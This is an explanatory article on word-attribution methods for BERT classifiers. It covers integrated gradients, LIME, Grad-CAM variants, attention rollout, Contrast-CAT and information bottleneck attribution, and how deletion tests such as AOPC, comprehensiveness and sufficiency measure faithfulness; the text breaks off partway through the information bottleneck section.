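# Scoring the importance of words in BERT-style models: attribution methods from image recognition, the choice of layer, and deletion tests

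## What does it mean to score the words behind a prediction?

Feature attribution is a branch of machine learning research that tries to explain single predictions. An attribution method takes one output of a trained model, such as the label "positive" for a film review, and gives each piece of the input a number that estimates how much it contributed. Researchers built many of these methods for image classifiers, where the pieces are pixels, and later applied them to text, where the pieces are words or parts of words. For example, Schulz, Sixt and colleagues introduced information bottleneck attribution for images in *Restricting the Flow* (2020), and Jiang, Tang and colleagues applied it to text the same year in *Inserting Information Bottlenecks for Attribution in Transformers*.

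Jiang and colleagues set out to explain the text model BERT, a neural network that Devlin, Chang and colleagues at Google described in *BERT* (2018). BERT turns a text into lists of numbers, and a small extra layer on top turns those numbers into a label.

### One review, from words to a probability

Take a very short review: "The plot is thin, but the acting is wonderful."

BERT's tokeniser splits the review into tokens, the units that the model reads, from a vocabulary of 30,000. It keeps common words whole and breaks rarer ones into pieces, marking each piece that continues a word with two hash signs, as in "##ed" or "##s". All the words in this review are common, so it becomes eleven tokens, including the comma and the full stop. The tokeniser then adds a special [CLS] token at the start and a separator at the end, which makes thirteen.

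Each token now becomes a vector, a list of 768 numbers in the base version of BERT. This vector, called the embedding, is the sum of three learned vectors: one for the token itself, one for its position in the text, and one that marks whether it belongs to the first or second text of a pair. In a single review, the third vector is the same for every token. The review's 13 tokens therefore enter the network as 13 × 768 = 9,984 numbers.

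BERT-base then passes these numbers through twelve layers. Each layer takes in thirteen vectors and outputs thirteen new ones of the same length, called hidden vectors. The layer design comes from the transformer, an architecture that *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) proposed for translation. Each layer has two steps.

The attention step moves information between positions. For each position the layer computes three shorter vectors, a query, a key and a value. It multiplies the query of one position with the keys of all positions, scales the results, and turns them into weights that add up to one. The output for that position is the average of all the value vectors under those weights:

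Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ / √dₖ) V

Here Q, K and V stack the queries, keys and values of all positions, dₖ is the dimension of a key, and softmax makes the weights positive and sum to one. BERT-base runs twelve of these computations in parallel in every layer, each with its own learned parameters. They let the vector at "wonderful" take in information from "acting", and the vector at [CLS] take in information from both.

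The feed-forward step works on each position separately. It expands the position's vector from 768 numbers to 3,072, applies a nonlinear function and reduces it back to 768.

Both steps have a residual connection, which means the layer adds the result of the step to the vector that went in and then rescales the sum. A layer therefore modifies its input rather than replacing it, which is one reason the vector at the position of "wonderful" can keep some connection to that word through many layers.

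After the twelfth layer the classifier uses one vector only, the one at [CLS]. It multiplies these 768 numbers by a learned set of weights for each class. The result is one number per class, the logit, and softmax converts the logits into probabilities:

p(positive) = exp(z_pos) / (exp(z_pos) + exp(z_neg))

If the logits are 2 for "positive" and −1 for "negative", the probability of "positive" is about 0.95. With two classes, the probability depends only on the gap between the logits, but not linearly. Shrinking the gap from 5 to 4 lowers the probability from 0.993 to 0.982, while shrinking it from 1 to 0 lowers it from 0.73 to 0.50. The same loss of evidence can look trivial in a confident prediction and large in a doubtful one, which affects any test that measures changes in probability.

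The parameters come from two rounds of training. In pre-training, Devlin and colleagues selected 15% of the tokens in a large body of books and Wikipedia articles, replaced most of them with a mask token, and trained the network to predict the originals. Fine-tuning then adjusts all of the network's roughly 110 million parameters, together with the new classifier weights, on labelled examples such as reviews marked positive or negative. Devlin and colleagues warn that the [CLS] vector is not a meaningful representation of a sentence without fine-tuning.

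Real reviews are longer than the one above, and BERT accepts at most 512 tokens. The film reviews in ERASER, a collection of datasets for testing explanations that DeYoung, Jain and colleagues released in 2019, average 774 tokens. Anyone using such texts with BERT has to shorten, split or leave out the long ones.

### What the score is

For a text of n tokens, Sun (2026), in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, writes the explanation as a list of n real numbers:

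a = (a₁, …, aₙ)

Each aᵢ is an attribution score, the estimated importance of token i to the prediction. A score always refers to a target class, the class whose probability one wants to explain. In the example, "wonderful" should count for "positive" and "thin" against it; if the target is "negative", the roles swap. Most work uses the model's predicted class as the target. Some uses the correct label, which differs from the predicted class only when the model is wrong. Mohebbi, Modarressi and Pilehvar (2021) use the correct label in *Exploring the Role of BERT Token Representations to Explain Sentence Probing Results* because they want to study BERT's vectors and not the classifier's mistakes.

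There are several ways to get the numbers. One can mask a token and record how the output changes, or fit a simple model to the classifier's behaviour on altered copies of the text. Many methods use gradients instead. A gradient is a rate of change: if y_c is the output for class c and h[k] is the k-th number in a token's vector, then

∂y_c / ∂h[k]

gives the change in y_c per unit of change in h[k], for very small changes. Networks are built so that one backward pass computes all these rates together, which makes gradients cheap. But a rate of change is not quite a contribution. Samek, Binder and colleagues put the objection in terms of pictures in *Evaluating the visualization of what a Deep Neural Network has learned* (2015): a gradient tells us which alterations would make an image look more or less like a car to the classifier, whereas the question was what in the image speaks for a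 car.

One score per token also cannot show interactions between tokens. In "not bad", neither word expresses praise on its own. Sun gives a fact-checking example in which a name matters because it occurs in both the claim and the evidence, a match that separate scores cannot express. Some methods therefore score pairs of tokens or phrases, though a single list of token scores remains the most common form.

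### Faithfulness and plausibility

The score a method gives a word is supposed to describe the model. If "wonderful" gets the highest score in our review, any reader would find that reasonable, but they would be judging the review rather than the model.

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, distinguish an explanation's plausibility, which is how convincing it is to humans, from its faithfulness, which is how accurately it reflects the model's reasoning process. People often conflate the two, but an explanation can have either without the other. If the classifier had learned to rely on the full stop, for example, a faithful explanation would highlight the full stop, and people would find it unconvincing.

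Their example of the danger is a judge who is given a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend and an explanation that sounds plausible but is wrong about the model. An explanation that looked like nonsense would have been better, because the judge would have been more likely to doubt it.

Jacovi and Goldberg also argue that a useful explanation isn't necessarily a faithful one. They imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model's answer is correct and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would soon learn to distrust answers with highlighted punctuation, and their decisions would improve, even though the highlights misrepresent which tokens mattered to the model.

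Jacovi and Goldberg argue that human judgement has no place in a test of faithfulness, because people who could tell which words the model relied on would not need the explanation. One of the measures in ERASER compares scores with passages that human annotators marked as important, which tests plausibility. I think the argument is hard to reject, but nobody has a list of the "true" scores for a network like BERT, so a test of faithfulness has to rely on indirect evidence. Jacovi and Goldberg expect no method to be perfectly faithful, and they call for measuring degrees of faithfulness instead of giving a yes-or-no answer.

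### What changes between pixels and tokens

An image heat map uses colour to show the attribution score of each pixel, in the shape of the original image. Samek and colleagues illustrate a good heat map with a handwritten 3. The map highlights the horizontal bar in the middle and the empty space on the left, because the missing stroke there distinguishes a 3 from an 8. A map that traced the whole digit would locate it but not explain the prediction. Schulz and colleagues mention a map that highlights the rails in a photograph of a locomotive. The map may be bad, or the network may actually recognise trains by their tracks.

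One can colour the words of a review in the same way, and the result looks much like the image version, but there are three underlying differences.

Each number in a pixel measures the amount of red, green or blue, and a higher value is brighter. A token is represented by 768 numbers, but Mohebbi and colleagues note that no single one of them stands for anything in particular. A method that works on the separate numbers must therefore combine 768 results into one score for the token, and there is more than one way to do so.

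Positions inside the network are also harder to match to parts of the input in BERT than in many image classifiers. Many image classifiers are convolutional networks, in which a layer computes each output from a small neighbourhood of its input, so the top left corner of a feature map still describes the top left of the image. Schulz and colleagues rely on this when they compute scores inside the network and enlarge the resulting map to the size of the photograph. In BERT, position 10 of a hidden layer still lines up with the tenth input token after [CLS], but attention connects every position to every other within a single layer. The vector at that position may therefore hold information from anywhere in the review, an effect known as token mixing.

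Deleting part of the input also changes a text more abruptly than an image. Samek and colleagues list four ways to wipe out a patch of an image: fill it with uniform random colours, with random colours that follow the statistics of real images, or with the average colour at that spot, or blur it. Each patch in their experiments covers 0.157% of the picture. A word can't be blurred or replaced with an average word, and deleting one token from an eleven-token review removes 9% of the text.

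Researchers remove words in different ways. Jiang and colleagues cut the token out, which shortens the text and shifts every later token to a new position. Edin, Motzfeldt and colleagues (2024), in *Normalized AOPC*, replace it with the mask token, which keeps the positions intact but inserts a symbol that appears in BERT's pre-training and not in ordinary fine-tuning. *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021) uses black pixels for images and the unknown-word token for film reviews. All of these methods can produce an out-of-distribution input, one unlike the training data.

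### The deletion test

The usual indirect sign of faithfulness is what happens when the supposedly important tokens disappear. If the scores are right about the model, the prediction should suffer. The deletion test turns this into a procedure, here in the form that Jiang and colleagues give it:

1. Compute an attribution score for every token, for one text and one target class.
2. Sort the tokens from the highest score to the lowest.
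3. Remove the top k tokens.
4. Run the original model on what remains and record the probability of the target class.
5. Repeat with a larger k until no tokens are left.

Write x for the full text, xₖ for the text after the removal of k tokens, and y for the target class. The probability drop is

dropₖ = p(y | x) − p(y | xₖ)

If deleting "wonderful" from our review lowers the model's confidence from 0.95 to 0.40, the drop is 0.55. The drop is negative if deleting a word raises the model's confidence.

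A single drop depends on the choice of k. Samek and colleagues therefore average over many levels of deletion. Plotted against k, the probabilities form a curve, and the average drop corresponds to the area between that curve and a horizontal line at the starting value. Hence the name, area over the perturbation curve, or AOPC:

AOPC = 1/(L + 1) × Σ dropₖ, summed over k = 0, 1, …, L

L is the number of deletion steps. Samek and colleagues also average the result over all images in the dataset. A curve that falls faster gives a larger AOPC.

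For texts of very different lengths, DeYoung and colleagues delete the top 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of tokens rather than fixed numbers of them. Suppose the drops at these five levels are 0.02, 0.10, 0.25, 0.40 and 0.43. The formula divides their sum, 1.20, by six because it includes the untouched text, whose drop is zero, and gives 0.20. Edin and colleagues leave out the zero term and delete one token at a time until none remain. Averaging the same five drops their way would give 0.24. The difference doesn't matter within a study, but it makes scores harder to compare between studies.

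DeYoung and colleagues distinguish two questions one can ask about a set of top-ranked tokens, which they call r:

comprehensiveness = p(y | x) − p(y | x without r)

sufficiency = p(y | x) − p(y | r alone)

Comprehensiveness is the drop after removing the top tokens, and a high value is good. Sufficiency is the drop after keeping only the top tokens, so a low value is good, despite the name. A method can do well on one measure and poorly on the other. For example, if a review calls the acting "wonderful" in one sentence and "superb" in the next, either word alone might be enough for a confident "positive" prediction. A method that picks out only "wonderful" would then do well on sufficiency but poorly on comprehensiveness, because "superb" remains after the deletion.

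Words can also be deleted in ascending order of score. Samek and colleagues call this order "least relevant first" and the descending order "most relevant first". In ascending order, "the" and "is" might be deleted early and "wonderful" last. If the scores are good, the probability should stay near its starting value through many deletions before it collapses. *Explaining Predictions of Non-Linear Classifiers in NLP* (2016) tested word deletion in both orders on text classifiers.

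Keeping the top k tokens of a text means deleting all the others, so sufficiency is a form of least-relevant-first deletion, and Edin and colleagues define it that way. They average over every level of deletion, from one missing token to an empty text. ERASER's version keeps between 1% and 50% of the tokens, so it covers only texts missing at least half their tokens. Because of this difference, two papers can report quite different sufficiency values for the same scores on the same model.

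## How do gradient and attention heat maps carry over from images to tokens?

A deletion test removes the top-ranked words of a review, so it first needs a method for ranking them. Most of the methods that researchers have applied to BERT come from image recognition. Each of these needed changes because BERT represents a token as a vector of 768 numbers and mixes information across positions from the first layer on.

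### Gradient times input

In a linear model, a feature's contribution is its coefficient times its value. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, treat the gradient as the deep network's counterpart of the coefficient, so the gradient times the feature value is a reasonable first attempt at attribution.

For an image, this gives a number for every colour value of every pixel. Nobody can take a gradient with respect to a word, though, because words are discrete and there is no slightly larger "wonderful". The calculation therefore starts from the token's embedding eᵢ and adds up the products over its dimensions:

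aᵢ = Σ eᵢ[k] × ∂y_c / ∂eᵢ[k], summed over k = 1, …, 768

Suppose the embedding of "wonderful" had only three numbers, (0.5, −1, 2), with gradients (2, 1, 0.5). The products are 1, −1 and 1, so the score is their sum, 1. One could also use the length of the gradient vector, but unlike the sum, a length is never negative, so "wonderful" and "thin" could both get a high score for "positive".

The trouble is that a gradient describes the function only at the input itself. Sundararajan and colleagues give an example with a single variable:

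f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x)

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, so the function 1 − ReLU(1 − x) rises from 0 at x = 0 to 1 at x = 1 and then stays flat. At x = 2 the gradient is zero, and so is gradient times input, even though moving x from 0 to 2 raised the output from 0 to 1.

BERT classifiers also have flat regions, where the gradient is close to zero. Softmax flattens out when a prediction is confident, but this shrinks every token's score by the same factor, and taking the gradient of the logit avoids it. Flat regions deeper in the network are a bigger problem because they can reduce one token's score to almost nothing without affecting its neighbour's. If a review contains both "wonderful" and "superb", and either word alone would be enough for a positive prediction, a small change to one of them may barely affect the output.

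### Integrated gradients and the choice of a baseline

Sundararajan and colleagues get around flat stretches by collecting gradients along a straight path from a neutral input, the baseline x′, to the real input x. They call the method integrated gradients (IG). For the k-th number of the input, the attribution is

IGₖ(x) = (xₖ − x′ₖ) × ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′)) / ∂xₖ dα

F is the model's output for the target class, and α runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the real input. On a computer, the integral becomes an average:

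1. Choose a baseline and look up its embeddings.
2. Create a series of inputs in small steps between the baseline and the text.
3. Compute the gradient at each step and average the gradients.
4. Multiply the average by the difference between text and baseline, and add up the 768 products for each token.

In the example above, the gradient is 1 on the first half of the path from 0 to 2 and 0 on the second half. Its average is 0.5, and multiplying that by the distance of 2 gives 1, the whole change in the output. The method needs between 20 and 300 runs of the model.

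The attributions always add up to F(x) − F(x′), a property that Sundararajan and colleagues call completeness. If a model gives "positive" a probability of 0.95 for our review and 0.45 for the baseline, the token scores add up to 0.50. Scores from gradient times input don't necessarily add up to this difference.

Scores from integrated gradients are relative to a baseline input. Sundararajan and colleagues suggest a black picture for images and all-zero embeddings for text, and they recommend checking that the model's output at the baseline is close to zero, so that the scores add up to roughly the prediction itself. A two-class sentiment model can't meet this condition for both classes, because the two probabilities add up to one. If the model gives the baseline a 0.9 probability of being negative, the word scores for a negative review add up to at most 0.1.

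Seldon's *Integrated gradients for transformers models*, a tutorial for the Alibi software library, applies the method to film reviews with DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT. Its baseline replaces each ordinary token with the padding token, which normally fills up short texts, and leaves special tokens such as [CLS] unchanged. Because the special tokens are identical in the baseline and the input, their scores are exactly zero. In one example, the model classifies "I love you, I like you, but I also kind of dislike you" as negative. "Dislike" gets a positive score for that class, and "love" gets a negative one.

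On text, however, the path that integrated gradients follows from the baseline to the input passes through vectors that belong to no word, such as the midpoint between the embeddings of the padding token and "wonderful". The method therefore averages over gradients at inputs the model has never had to process. With images, the midpoint between black and a photograph is a darker version of the photograph.

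Completeness also doesn't settle how to divide the total among the inputs. Suppose a function returns the smaller of two inputs, the baseline is (0, 0) and the input is (1, 3), so the output rises from 0 to 1. Integrated gradients gives all the credit to the first input, since it is the smaller one along the entire path. The Shapley-Shubik method from economics switches the inputs on one at a time, in every possible order, and averages the results, which gives each input 0.5. Both answers add up to 1, and Sundararajan and colleagues concede that preferring one over the other is somewhat subjective.

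### LIME on words

LIME works without gradients. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, designed it for any classifier, including one whose inner workings are hidden. It fits a simple linear model to the classifier's behaviour near one input and uses the coefficients as scores. For a text, the procedure is as follows:

1. Describe the text by a list of ones, one for each word present.
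2. Create copies with random words missing, and choose at random how many words each copy keeps.
3. Run the classifier on every copy and record the probability of the target class.
4. Give copies that are closer to the original a larger weight.
5. Find the linear model that best predicts the recorded probabilities from the presence and absence of words.

In symbols, LIME looks for the coefficients w that minimise

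Σ π(z) × (f(z) − w · z′)²

Here z is a thinned copy, z′ is its list of ones and zeros, f(z) is the classifier's probability, and π(z) is the weight, which decreases exponentially with the squared distance from the original. Ribeiro and colleagues also limit the explanation to K words, which they select before the final fit. The image version is the same except that it greys out patches of similar pixels, called super-pixels, instead of removing words.

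LIME can expose a bad model even when its accuracy is high. Ribeiro and colleagues applied it to a classifier that sorted newsgroup posts into "Christianity" and "Atheism" with 94% accuracy on held-out posts. The words behind one of its predictions included "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which have nothing to do with either subject. "Posting" occurred in 22% of the training posts, and 99% of those belonged to "Atheism".

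A linear model assumes that each word has a fixed effect, which is often wrong for language. Suppose a classifier gives these probabilities of "positive":

| Text | Probability of "positive" |
|---|---|
| not bad | 0.8 |
| bad | 0.1 |
| not | 0.4 |
| (empty) | 0.5 |

If all four copies count equally and the linear model includes a constant, the best fit gives "not" a coefficient of 0.3 and "bad" a coefficient of zero. Yet deleting "bad" from "not bad" lowers the probability by 0.4. "Bad" raises the probability when "not" is present and lowers it when "not" is absent, and the fit averages the two effects. Giving nearby copies more weight reduces this problem but doesn't remove it. Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge that there may be no faithful linear explanation if the classifier is highly non-linear even close to the input, and they suggest reporting how well the linear model fits.

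The scores also depend on which copies are randomly drawn. Ribeiro and colleagues considered LIME fairly robust to this noise because of the weighting, but *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) concluded that LIME explanations contain several sources of uncertainty that users should not overlook. More copies reduce the sampling noise, but each one requires a run of the classifier. In *Human-grounded Evaluations of Explanation Methods for Text Classification*, Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni (2019) used 5,000 copies per text, many times the number of runs integrated gradients needs.

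### Grad-CAM and the average over positions

Grad-CAM, short for gradient-weighted class activation mapping, is a 2017 method for convolutional image classifiers. It computes scores from a layer inside the network, usually the last convolutional one. The layer's output consists of many channels. Each channel is a grid of numbers, and each number records how strongly one pattern is present at one place in the image. Grad-CAM first gives every channel k a weight, which is the gradient averaged over all positions of the H × W grid:

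wₖ = 1/(HW) × Σ ∂y_c / ∂Aₖ[u, v], summed over all positions (u, v)

It then uses these weights to add up the channels at each position and sets negative results to zero:

score[u, v] = ReLU(Σ wₖ × Aₖ[u, v]), summed over all channels k

The average makes sense for a convolutional network, which applies the same filter everywhere. If channel 12 responds to whiskers, it responds to them wherever they appear in the image, so a single weight can express how much whiskers matter for "cat".

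For tokens, the average can reverse the ranking. Take a layer with two dimensions and two tokens:

| | Activation | Gradient | Score with its own gradient | Score with the averaged gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token A | (2, 1) | (0.5, 0) | 1.0 | 0.4 |
| Token B | (3, 1) | (−0.1, 0) | −0.3 | 0.6 |

The averaged gradient is (0.2, 0). When each token is scored with its own gradient, token A supports the class and token B counts against it. With the averaged gradient, both support the class and B scores higher. A deletion test based on the averaged scores would start with the wrong token.

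Gradients differ this much between positions because the classifier reads only [CLS]. Any other token can affect the result only if later layers carry its information to [CLS]. No layers follow the last one, so the gradient at its output is zero at every position except [CLS], as Chefer, Gur and Wolf (2020) point out in *Transformer Interpretability Beyond Attention Visualization*. Every word's score is then based on the gradient at [CLS] if the average includes that position, and is zero if it doesn't.

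There is one design in which the average does no damage. Lee (2022), in *Better Reasoning Behind Classification Predictions with BERT for Fake News Detection*, averages the last hidden vectors of all tokens and passes the result to a linear layer. The logit for class c is then

y_c = Σ wₖ × (1/n) × Σ hᵢ[k], summed over all dimensions k and all n tokens i

The gradient with respect to hᵢ[k] is wₖ/n at every position, so the average equals each token's own gradient. The method needs a different classifier from the usual one, so the scores explain a model built to suit the method. When Lee coloured the 10% of words with the highest scores, those in fake articles were mostly informal phrases and punctuation marks such as "@" and "!".

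Convolutional text classifiers avoid the problem in another way. Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni built a version of Grad-CAM for a network that keeps only the strongest response of each filter, so each number that reaches the classifier comes from one known phrase of two to four words. If the number's gradient is positive, they multiply the two and assign the result to every word in the phrase.

Vision transformers, which cut an image into patches and process them as tokens, raise the same difficulty as BERT, and much of the literature does not address it. Wall, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Grad-CAM for Vision Transformers*, examined 175 papers that apply Grad-CAM or a close relative to such models. Of these, 101 cited only methods designed for convolutional networks. Wall and colleagues count well over 100 plausible Grad-CAM maps for a single standard model and image, depending on the layer,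 the kind of activation and the gradients used. Some of their maps highlight the dog in the picture, and others highlight its surroundings. Naming Grad-CAM as the method is therefore not enough for readers to reproduce a heat map from a transformer, whether its tokens are patches or words.

### AttCAT: each token keeps its own gradient

In 2022 Qiang, Pan and colleagues, in *AttCAT*, dropped the average. They multiply each token's hidden vector by that token's own gradient, which is gradient times input applied inside the network. They then multiply the result by the attention weight of the token, averaged over the heads (the parallel attention computations in each layer), and add up the results from all layers:

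AttCATᵢ = Σ αᵢˡ × Σ hᵢˡ[k] × ∂y_c / ∂hᵢˡ[k], summed over layers l and dimensions k

Here hᵢˡ is the hidden vector of token i after layer l, and αᵢˡ is the token's average attention weight in that layer. Qiang and colleagues include attention because, in their view, the product of vector and gradient does not capture the interaction between tokens. They also omit Grad-CAM's final ReLU, so that a token can count against the class.

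In one example, BERT classifies "i do not like this movie" as negative. "Not" gets the highest score, 0.72, and "like" the lowest, −0.37. An attention map alone could show that both words matter, but not that "not" supports the classification and "like" counts against it.

In this example, the last layer's scores are all zero to two decimal places because the gradient at every word is zero there. Qiang and colleagues attribute the weak scores of deep layers to token vectors becoming more and more alike, but that explanation isn't needed for the last layer. AttCAT avoids the problem by summing the scores over all layers, though this doesn't show whether many layers work better than one well-chosen layer.

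### Grad-SAM: gradients of the attention weights

Grad-SAM, which Barkan, Hauon and colleagues (2021), in *Grad-SAM*, introduced a year before AttCAT, ignores the hidden vectors and works on the attention weights. BERT-base has 144 heads across its layers. For our review of 13 tokens, each head produces a 13 × 13 table of weights, one for every pair of positions. Grad-SAM multiplies each weight by the gradient of the logit with respect to that weight, after setting negative gradients to zero:

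rᵢ = 1/(LMN) × Σ Aᵢⱼ × ReLU(∂y_c / ∂Aᵢⱼ), summed over layers, heads and positions j

L is the number of layers, M the number of heads per layer and N the number of tokens. A token scores highly if it receives a lot of attention and more attention to it would raise the logit. Barkan and colleagues exclude [CLS] and the other special tokens from the ranking.

The order of the indices matters when implementing the formula. Barkan and colleagues describe Aᵢⱼ as the attention that token i receives from token j. In the more common layout, which Chefer and colleagues use, row i contains the attention that token i gives to the others, so the same sum would measure something else.

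Barkan and colleagues set the negative gradients to zero so that they don't obscure the few large attention weights with positive gradients. Most attention weights are close to zero, and many of these have negative gradients, whose effect adds up over thousands of pairs.

Two tests supported the design. In one, Barkan and colleagues kept only the highest-ranked tokens and masked the rest. On IMDB, a collection of film reviews, the top 30% of tokens gave an F1 score of 0.949, compared with 0.957 for the full text. (F1 measures correct classification by combining precision and recall.) Without the ReLU, which removes negative gradients, F1 fell to 0.743, so the ReLU is essential to the method. But a much simpler score, the attention from [CLS] to each token, reached 0.941. When 30% of a long review is kept, many rankings will include enough opinion words to get the label right.

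In the other test, Barkan and colleagues masked the top 20% of tokens. Accuracy fell by 0.195 on SST, a set of single sentences from film reviews, and by 0.065 on IMDB. They call the measure AOPC, but their figures are losses of accuracy, not of probability. If masking lowers the probability of the correct class from 0.99 to 0.55, the predicted label stays the same and the loss is zero. The small figure for IMDB therefore shows that the prediction rarely flipped, as one would expect if long reviews repeat their verdict, but the masked words may still have had a large effect on the probability.

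Masking the tokens selected by Grad-SAM caused the largest loss on three of the four datasets. The exception was AG News, a set of news articles sorted by subject, where masking them caused a loss of 0.140, compared with 0.177 for the tokens with the most attention from [CLS].

### Attention rollout and relevance propagation

AttCAT and Grad-SAM score each layer separately and add up the results. Attention rollout, a method that Abnar and Zuidema published in 2020, follows information from layer to layer instead. Suppose "acting" takes 0.3 of its attention from "wonderful" in one layer, and [CLS] takes 0.5 of its attention from "acting" in the next. The route from "wonderful" through "acting" to [CLS] then has a strength of 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.15. Rollout adds up all such routes, which amounts to multiplying the attention tables of all the layers:

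Âˡ = I + average of Aˡ over the heads

rollout = Â¹² × Â¹¹ × … × Â¹

Â¹² belongs to the last layer. The identity matrix I represents the residual connection, which carries each position's own vector forward. The row for [CLS] in the final table gives the scores.

These formulas don't include the target class, so rollout gives "wonderful" the same score whether one wants to explain "positive" or "negative". It also leaves out the value vectors, which hold the information that attention moves, so a token can get a high score even when it passes on very little.

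Chefer and colleagues keep the multiplication but change the values in the tables. They build on layer-wise relevance propagation, which starts with a relevance of 1 at the target class and distributes it backwards through the network. The method divides each unit's relevance among its inputs in proportion to their contributions. If two inputs contributed 3 and 1 to a unit with relevance 1, they receive 0.75 and 0.25. The total relevance stays the same from layer to layer.

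The rule was made for networks in which ReLU keeps all activations at zero or above, and it fails in several parts of a transformer. Transformer activations can be negative, so Chefer and colleagues propagate only positive contributions through the ordinary layers. Residual connections add two vectors, and if these contribute 101 and −100 to a sum of 1, their proportional shares are also 101 and −100. Such numbers become extremely large over many layers, so Chefer and colleagues rescale the shares by their absolute size, to about 0.502 and 0.498. They apply the same correction where attention multiplies two matrices, because the original rule doesn't preserve the total there.

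Once every attention weight has a relevance R and a gradient ∇A, the modified table for each layer is

Āˡ = I + average over the heads of the positive part of (∇Aˡ × Rˡ)

with the product taken entry by entry. These tables replace Â in the multiplication, and the scores again come from the row for [CLS]. Since both R and ∇A start from the target class, different classes can now produce different scores.

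Chefer and colleagues offered weaker evidence for text than for images. On photographs, they masked the most relevant pixels first and tracked the model's accuracy. The area under the accuracy curve, where lower is better, was 17.0% for their method, 20.1% for rollout and 24.0% for the last layer's attention. On film reviews from ERASER, they measured how well the top 10 to 80 tokens matched passages that people had marked as reasons for the verdict. Their method scored highest, but this test measures plausibility to people rather than whether the model relied on those tokens.

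Han, Lee and Lee (2025) tested how much the scores depend on the class in *Contrast-CAT*. They ranked the tokens of each text once for each of two classes and correlated the two rankings. For rollout, the correlation was 1.00 on all four of their sentiment datasets, as its formula implies. For the method of Chefer and colleagues, it ranged from 0.06 on IMDB to 0.34 on SST2 (the two-class version of SST), and for AttCAT it was below 0.05 on all four. But a low correlation doesn't make a method good. Ranking tokens by the gradients of the attention weights alone also gave correlations below 0.05, but that ranking did very badly when Han and colleagues deleted its top tokens.

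### Contrast-CAT: subtracting texts of another class

Han and colleagues start from a weakness they see in AttCAT. A hidden vector contains a lot of information unrelated to the class, such as grammar and position, and multiplying the whole vector by its gradient lets some of that information into the score. In their example, BERT classifies the review "It is very slow" as negative, but AttCAT misses the importance of "slow".

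Their remedy is to subtract the hidden vectors of a reference text, one to which the model gives almost no probability of the target class:

scoreᵢ = Σ αᵢˡ × Σ (hᵢˡ[k] − rᵢˡ[k]) × ∂y_c / ∂hᵢˡ[k], summed over layers l and dimensions k

This is AttCAT's formula, except that it subtracts rᵢˡ, the reference's hidden vector at the same position and layer. Suppose a token has the vector (5, 2) and the gradient (0.2, 0.3). Before the attention weight is applied, AttCAT's product is 1.0 + 0.6 = 1.6. If the reference vector is (5, 0), the difference is (0, 2) and the product is 0.6. The first dimension contributes nothing because it has the same value in the reference, a text of the opposite class.

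The subtraction resembles the baseline in integrated gradients, but the reference is a real text that the model can process normally. Contrast-CAT also uses only the gradient at the input rather than an average along a path, so it can still understate a word's importance where the model's output is flat. Pairing words by position is also somewhat arbitrary. One of the references for "It is very slow" is "It is a whole lot of fun", so the formula compares "slow" with "whole" only because both are the fourth word.

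Han and colleagues use 30 references per class to depend less on any single comparison. They take the references from the training data and use only those with a probability below 0.001 for the target class. They compute one set of scores per reference and average the sets that do well in a deletion test of their own.

They tested the method on BERT-base with four sentiment datasets: Amazon and Yelp reviews, SST2 and IMDB. They drew 2,000 random texts from each test set except SST2's, which is smaller and which they used in full. They deleted between 10% and 90% of the tokens in steps of 10 percentage points and recorded the average drop in the probability of the target class. The table gives the area under the curve of these drops. For the first four columns, they deleted the highest-ranked tokens first, so a larger number is better. For the last column, they deleted the lowest-ranked tokens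 first, so a smaller number is better.

| Method | Amazon | Yelp | SST2 | IMDB | IMDB, lowest-ranked first |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention rollout | 0.327 | 0.282 | 0.329 | 0.339 | 0.126 |
| Grad-SAM | 0.312 | 0.235 | 0.356 | 0.266 | 0.118 |
| Chefer and colleagues | 0.461 | 0.473 | 0.432 | 0.458 | 0.061 |
| AttCAT | 0.527 | 0.470 | 0.461 | 0.644 | 0.119 |
| TIS | 0.560 | 0.494 | 0.463 | 0.618 | 0.135 |
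| Contrast-CAT | 0.703 | 0.687 | 0.654 | 0.738 | 0.047 |

TIS is a 2023 method that masks groups of tokens and measures the change in the output. Contrast-CAT leads in every column. On average over the four datasets, its area is 1.3 times that of the next best method. The lead comes partly from the filtering step, which selects Contrast-CAT's scores with the same kind of test used to rank the methods here.

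Han and colleagues also varied the reference texts. On IMDB, the area fell from 0.738 with references of the opposite class to 0.124 with references of the same class as the target. With random training texts it was 0.634, close to AttCAT's 0.644. The gain over AttCAT on IMDB therefore depends on subtracting texts of the opposite class.

Grad-SAM's position is surprising given the 2021 results. On IMDB it falls behind both rollout and the plain attention weights of the last layer, which reach 0.335. But the two studies measured different things. Barkan and colleagues masked a fixed 20% of the tokens and counted changed labels, while Han and colleagues deleted up to 90% and measured probabilities. Grad-SAM is about as good as AttCAT at finding the words that can be deleted from an IMDB review with little effect (last column), but much worse at finding the words that matter most. The method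 of Chefer and colleagues also does worse than AttCAT when the top-ranked words are deleted first, but clearly better when the bottom-ranked words are.

Han and colleagues found that Contrast-CAT performed best among the methods they tested, which were based on attention, relevance propagation and activations. They did not test LIME, integrated gradients or information bottleneck attribution, so their comparison doesn't show whether Contrast-CAT outperforms those methods.

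## How does an information bottleneck score each token?

Information bottleneck attribution (IBA) also computes its scores from inside the network. It adds as much noise to a layer's hidden vectors as it can while preserving the prediction, then measures how much of each vector it had to keep. It doesn't multiply activations by gradients or need a reference text. Jiang and colleagues applied it to BERT with few changes from the image version by Schulz and colleagues. The idea dates from 2000, when Tishby, Pereira and Bialek described how to compress an input so that it still predicts a label but retains little else.

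### Mixing activations with noise

Take one layer of BERT, say the ninth, and write R for its output. For our 13-token review, R consists of 9,984 numbers. IBA inserts an extra step after this layer, which passes on a noisy version Z:

Z = λR + (1 − λ)ε

Each of the 9,984 numbers has its own mask weight λ, between 0 and 1, and its own random noise ε. The next layer receives the original activation if λ is 1 and only noise if λ is 0. BERT's parameters do not change.

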